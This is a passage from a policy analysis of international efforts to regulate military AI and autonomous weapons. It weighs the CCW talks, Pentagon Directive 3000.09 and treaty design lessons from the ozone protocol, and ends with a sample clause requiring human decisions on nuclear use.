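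These dates also help test the claim that narrow agreements drain effort from the talks. American and Russian opposition to a treaty was public at least four years before the United States, Britain and France made the first nuclear pledge in August 2022. The talks then went better for a while, as CCW members agreed on the 2023 mandate and began work on the rolling text before the Lima statement of November 2024. If nuclear pledges seriously drained effort from the talks, progress should have slowed in those years. The American position hardened in 2025, but the change of president is a simpler explanation for that than the Lima statement.

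The pledges could still have prolonged opposition that began for other reasons. The dates can't rule this out, because nobody knows whether the United States would have softened its position by 2026 without them. But there is no sign that it was about to, and the desire for military advantage and the consensus rule would have been enough to block a treaty without the pledges.

### The Pentagon directive as a substitute

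A national policy on autonomous weapons is a more natural substitute for a treaty than a nuclear pledge is, because it covers the same weapons the treaty would. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in November 2012, a year before the CCW took up the subject, and revised it in January 2023. A government with such a policy can argue that it already regulates itself.

The directive mostly sets requirements for how officials design, test and approve weapons. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said the revised version "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

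A government can also rewrite its own policy at any time. In June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026). The government had not published a new version by the end of September, when the deadline had passed, and none seems to have appeared since. It is therefore unclear whether the requirements for human judgement have weakened, stayed the same or gained new exceptions.

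Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should revise its directive's definitions rather than replace them, since people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Clearer definitions could make the policy stricter in practice, because fewer weapons would escape review by accident.

The timing suggests a link, though. Several clauses of the 2023 directive, including ones that rely on human judgement to check weapons, resemble the passages that American diplomats helped to remove from the experts' draft in September, during the review. The diplomats may have wanted to prevent an international text from setting standards that the Pentagon was about to relax, or they may just have had instructions to keep every option open until the review was finished.

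If the directive has taken the place of a treaty in American thinking, it is a poor substitute for other governments, which can't enforce it and can't currently read the version that will replace it. But the directive probably did not cause American opposition to a treaty. A Pentagon that wanted to keep its options open would have preferred its own rules to international ones from the start, and the directive is better understood as a result of that preference.

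### The General Assembly or a treaty among willing states

Supporters of a treaty could now ask the General Assembly to start negotiations. Russia alone could not block them there, and states outside the CCW would have a say. The 163 votes for October's resolution suggest that a comfortable majority wants some action. However, the resolution asked the CCW to negotiate, and some governments supported it because they trusted the CCW's consensus rule to protect them. Fewer would vote to move the talks to a forum where a majority could decide the text.

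They could also negotiate among themselves, as the supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans did. After the 2021 failure, some people thought this was the best chance in years for effective action, according to Fortune (2021). States returned to the CCW instead, and five years later they have a draft text but no treaty.

A treaty among willing states would leave out the United States, Russia and Israel, and perhaps most of the other countries that resisted in Geneva, but it might still be useful. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that, unlike nuclear weapons, some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or build. If so, the weapons will spread well beyond the major military powers, and a hundred governments that refused to make, buy or sell them could slow that spread. Those governments would have more trouble stopping armed groups that assemble drones from commercial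 parts.

The new CCW mandate may do more to delay such a treaty than any nuclear pledge has. It will occupy the same diplomats until 2028, and it gives cautious governments a respectable reason to wait. Stop Killer Robots warned before the conference that a mandate with no specified outcome would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". Because the 2026 talks partly succeeded, the treaty's supporters may stay in them rather than leave, as supporters of a landmine ban were free to do after the 1996 talks clearly failed.

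Staying in the CCW talks may be worthwhile, because two more years of work could settle definitions that any treaty would need, and a text Russia helped write would be worth more than one it ignored. Supporters could also stay while negotiating a treaty separately, if they have enough people. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition ban, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. If a separate process began in January 2027 and kept to that pace, it would finish in the spring of 2028, the year the CCW's experts are due to report.

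## Drafting a narrow agreement so that it can be widened

Whoever writes the next agreement on military AI, whether at a summit, in the CCW or among willing states, will probably have to leave something out. The drafters can still make it easier or harder for governments to return to it later. The earlier agreements suggest six choices that might matter:

- A continuation clause is stronger in an article than in a preamble, and stronger still with a date for the first meeting. The 1963 promise was in a preamble and had no date.
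- A statement that the parties do not approve of what the rule leaves out would make it harder to cite an anti-personnel ban in defence of autonomous attacks on crewed vehicles.
- A fixed review date brings governments back to the subject. An expiry date puts more pressure on those who value the agreement, as in 1995, but it can also end a useful rule, as it did with New START.
- An amendment procedure without a single-state veto lets most of the members act when one government stalls.
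- Definitions should work beyond the first case. If a treaty defines human control by what a person must be able to do, the same words can apply to a launch order and a target list.
- Governments should avoid side payments that expand the permitted activity, such as the underground tests that Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs.

### How the ozone limits tightened

The clearest example of planned widening comes from environmental law. The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) required governments to cooperate on research, exchange information, and take measures if they found that human activities were harming the ozone layer. It did not limit any chemicals, but governments agreed to work "with a view to the adoption of protocols" and set up a regular conference that could adopt them.

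Two years later, the Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The original text, reprinted as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), named the elimination of such chemicals as the ultimate objective but required much less. A country that consumed 100 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 would have had to cut its consumption to 80 tonnes from July 1993 and 50 from July 1998.

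The protocol also required the parties to review its limits starting in 1990, and at least every four years after that, with the help of expert panels. They could then tighten the limits by consensus or, if that failed, by a two-thirds vote of parties that together accounted for at least half of total consumption. The decision needed no ratification. It bound every party, including those that had voted against it, and normally took effect six months after they received notice.

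Even the planned cut to 50 percent had a useful default. It would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to change it, so the governments that wanted a delay had to win that majority.

The parties first tightened the limits in London in June 1990, and the changes took effect the following March, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The TTBT, by comparison, took more than sixteen years to enter into force. After the parties tightened the limits again in Copenhagen in 1992, the country in the example could consume only 25 tonnes in 1994 and none from 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential. Later changes could be as small as the one recorded in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. In 1995 the parties tightened the limit on one group of substitutes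 by replacing the words "three point one" with "two point eight".

Adding a new chemical was harder, because it required an amendment that bound only the states that accepted it. Companies had replaced CFCs partly with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer, and later with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage it but warm the climate. The parties responded to this displacement by amending the protocol to cover HCFCs and then, in 2016, HFCs. The Interim Agreement of 1972 had no comparable procedure for extending its limits to warheads once both sides had turned to MIRVs.

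The amended *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) restricts trade with states that refuse an amendment. Parties may not import controlled chemicals from non-parties, and a state that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical.

### Why ozone was an easier case

Some of the companies that had lobbied against the protocol later developed profitable substitutes. By the early 1990s they wanted stricter limits, which would enlarge the market for their new products, according to *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*. The early limits had therefore created support for later ones, much as tariff cuts can strengthen exporters who then lobby for further cuts.

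The chemicals were also easy to count. The protocol weights each tonne by the damage it can do to the ozone layer and then uses simple arithmetic:

Consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 100 weighted tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 has consumed 90. Since 1993, exports to states outside the protocol have not reduced this total. If 10 of the 30 exported tonnes went to an outsider, the country's consumption would be 100, so selling to outsiders uses up the seller's own allowance. Parties report their figures every year, and an importer's records can help expose an exporter's mistakes.

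Nobody has a similar unit for autonomy. An army can copy targeting software without importing anything, and a drone that needs a pilot's approval may look identical to one that doesn't. Partial substitutes exist, such as drones that lock on to a target chosen by a pilot. A company that sold them might support a ban on drones that select human targets without a pilot, but an army short of pilots would still want the banned drones.

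Rivalry was also a smaller obstacle to agreement on ozone, because giving up CFCs did not make a country easier to invade, as giving up an effective weapon might. As scientists learned more about the damage over Antarctica, every government had the same reason to tighten the limits. Armies, in contrast, tend to keep evidence of their own systems' failures secret.

The ozone negotiators did make a concession that expanded the permitted activity. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply and could increase their consumption in the meantime, up to 0.3 kilograms per person. But this growth had a cap and an end date, unlike the testing programme that the Joint Chiefs obtained. China and India still refused to join without financial help, so the parties created a fund in 1990. Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, think the fund probably helped bring both countries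 in.

### Do treaties that start small get stronger?

Laurens and colleagues followed 371 environmental treaties and found that governments had added a protocol or amendment to only 38 percent by the end of 2015. Böhmelt (2026), in *Dynamic environmental agreements and lower income countries*, uses a set of 647 treaties, leaves out protocols, and puts the share at almost 16 percent. Both figures include recent treaties with little time to change, and a formal change may be minor. They still suggest that a government shouldn't count on a modest first agreement growing by itself.

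Treaties changed more often if they had a standing body where members met regularly, or a clause on how to amend them. *Using Trade Provisions* found that treaties that restricted trade also had more amendments and attracted more members. But having a procedure for amendment doesn't guarantee that a treaty will change. Governments have never amended the 1977 treaty against using environmental changes as a weapon, even though it provides for amendments and review conferences, and new techniques have appeared since.

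The alternative is to start with few members and demanding terms, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended. Gilligan (2004) illustrates their reasoning with the Treaty of Rome, whose six founders integrated their economies further than they could have if less enthusiastic countries had taken part. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* similarly finds that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, increased trade most when they had the fewest members, and that the effect faded as more countries joined.

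Adding members does not always weaken an agreement, though. Ten countries, most of them interested in hunting whales, signed the whaling convention of 1946. By 1982 it had 37 members, many with no whaling industry, and they cut the limit on commercial catches to zero. In Gilligan's own model, size and depth conflict only where all members have to follow the same policy. The ozone treaty avoided the conflict by giving developing countries later deadlines. That would be harder with weapons, because a state that gave up its drones would be unlikely to let a rival keep the same kind for another ten years.

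### What the AI texts lack

The table compares the ozone protocol, six arms control agreements and four recent texts on military AI. A dash means no such provision is known.

| Agreement | Promise of further talks | Statement about what it omits | Review or expiry | Amendment without a single-state veto | Definitions that carry over | Side payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Aim of elimination in the preamble | Stricter measures allowed | Review at least every four years | Yes | Yes, through lists of chemicals | Temporary growth for developing countries |
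| PTBT (1963) | In the preamble | Partial | — | No | Yes | More underground tests |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | In an article | Partial | Review after five years | Yes, for states that accept | Partly | — |
| Interim Agreement (1972) | In an article | Later limits left open | Five-year expiry | No | No, launchers only | Modernisation allowed |
| TTBT (1974) | In an article | — | Renewable five-year terms | No | Partly | Nearly two years for larger tests |
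| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | — | — | CCW reviews | No | No | — |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | — | — | Review after five years | Yes, for states that accept | No | — |
| Lima statement (2024) | — | — | — | — | No | — |
| Resolution 80/23 (2025) | Urges more pledges | — | On the 2026 agenda | A majority can pass a new text | Partly | — |
| Shenzhen understanding (2026) | — | — | — | — | No, "major" is undefined | — |
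| CCW mandate (2026) | Talks on an instrument | — | Report due in 2028 | No | No, omits target lists | — |

The Lima statement has none of the features that might help governments widen it. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) suggested building on it with official talks about military AI in general, but neither government had promised them. The Shenzhen understanding has no published text for officials to extend.

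Resolution 80/23 comes closest to the ozone model, since it covers whole NC3 systems and puts the subject back on the agenda. But it isn't binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The CCW mandate has a date, but any state can still veto an agreement. The "framework protocol" that diplomats floated in November might have followed the Vienna approach of general duties first and limits later, but the CCW would still have had to agree on each limit by consensus. None of the four texts is known to state that leaving something out does not mean approving it. Such a statement would probably be the easiest feature to add.

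In the table, four arms control agreements promised further talks, and a broader agreement followed each of them 19 to 33 years later. None has followed the two that made no such promise. This suggests that continuation clauses help, but six cases are very few, and the PTBT and TTBT led to the same treaty. Governments also tended to include the promise when many states were already demanding the wider rule, so it may mostly have reflected a demand that would have existed anyway. Few people were asking for a wider treaty on lasers, so there was little reason to promise one.

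The same doubt applies to the research on environmental treaties. Governments that expect to tighten an agreement have a reason to write a good amendment procedure, so the expectation might explain both the procedure and the later changes. Laurens and colleagues try to reduce this problem by accounting for differences between the treaties, but they admit that they may have missed some causes. Böhmelt has similar concerns and argues for looking more closely at states' behavior and characteristics. According to Böhmelt, poorer countries that depend on polluting exports have reason to resist stricter rules. States that export drones might behave similarly.

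An agreement's design probably matters most when governments are divided or distracted rather than firmly opposed. A meeting on a fixed date can help supporters who would otherwise struggle to get the subject on the agenda, but it can't make a government give up a weapon it has decided to keep.

### A sample clause for nuclear use

A nuclear agreement that left room for a wider rule might include these lines:

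> A human being shall make every decision to use nuclear weapons, with enough time and information to reject any recommendation from software. This rule does not imply approval of automation in any other use of force. The parties shall meet every two years to negotiate in good faith on extending it, first to nuclear warning and planning and then to conventional weapons. Two-thirds of the parties may adopt an extension, which shall bind each party that accepts it.

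The phrase "every decision to use nuclear weapons" stays close to the wording China and the United States published in Lima, but "every" would also cover strikes after the first. A government might refuse this wording because it expects to delegate decisions about later strikes. Russia would also have to explain how its Perimeter system fits the rule.

The phrase "enough time and information to reject any recommendation" describes control by what the person can do, so governments could reuse it for an officer who approves a target list. It also avoids the term NC3. Su and colleagues note that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition covers much more infrastructure. Nuclear-armed states might object most to "enough time". A president with twelve minutes before missiles arrived might not have enough, and a state that plans to launch on warning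 could hardly promise more. Rivals might also demand proof, which would require the state to reveal how its warning system works.

A sentence saying that the nuclear rule "does not imply approval" of other automation would stop a government from presenting the rule as permission to automate everything else. Although the sentence would not restrict any weapon, a nuclear-armed state might still refuse it, because it implies that other automation needs a justification and campaigners would certainly quote it. The drafters could offer a milder sentence saying that the rule leaves each party's position on other weapons unchanged.

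"Meet every two years" sets a timetable. "Beginning with nuclear warning and planning" keeps the talks from drifting onto easier subjects and puts the systems closest to the existing promise first. As with the Biological Weapons Convention, a party could attend every meeting and reject every proposal. Even so, the three Western nuclear powers might well refuse to promise a meeting every two years, since they voted against resolution 80/23, which put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for 2026. The mention of conventional weapons alone could lead the American and Russian governments to refuse, given their position in the CCW. The clause has no expiry date, because a lapse would remove the protection and suit any party that regretted the promise.

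Under the last sentence, no state can veto an extension, and any state can stay out of it. If all nine nuclear-armed states joined, six could adopt an extension. With only two parties, both would have to agree, so the sentence would matter only if others joined. *Treaty amendment procedures*, Bélanger and Morin's survey of 491 such procedures in environmental agreements, describes two opposing views of amendment. Some analysts fear that states will be bound without their consent, while others welcome a way around the "tyranny of consensus". The sample clause is meant to satisfy both, but it would limit the states that accepted an extension and not a rival that refused it. Those states would probably insist that the extension take effect only once their rivals had joined, which would bring back the veto that has kept the CTBT from entering into force.

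No wording in the clause prevents a harmful side payment, because a president would make that bargain at home with generals and legislators. The president could limit the damage by offering them something that makes human control easier, such as more staff for warning centres or independent sensors, instead of money for further automation.

Nuclear-armed states would most readily accept the opening words, which add little to what most of them have already promised. Other governments could then press for the sentence about approval and for one meeting on a fixed date, since neither would require anyone to give up a weapon.
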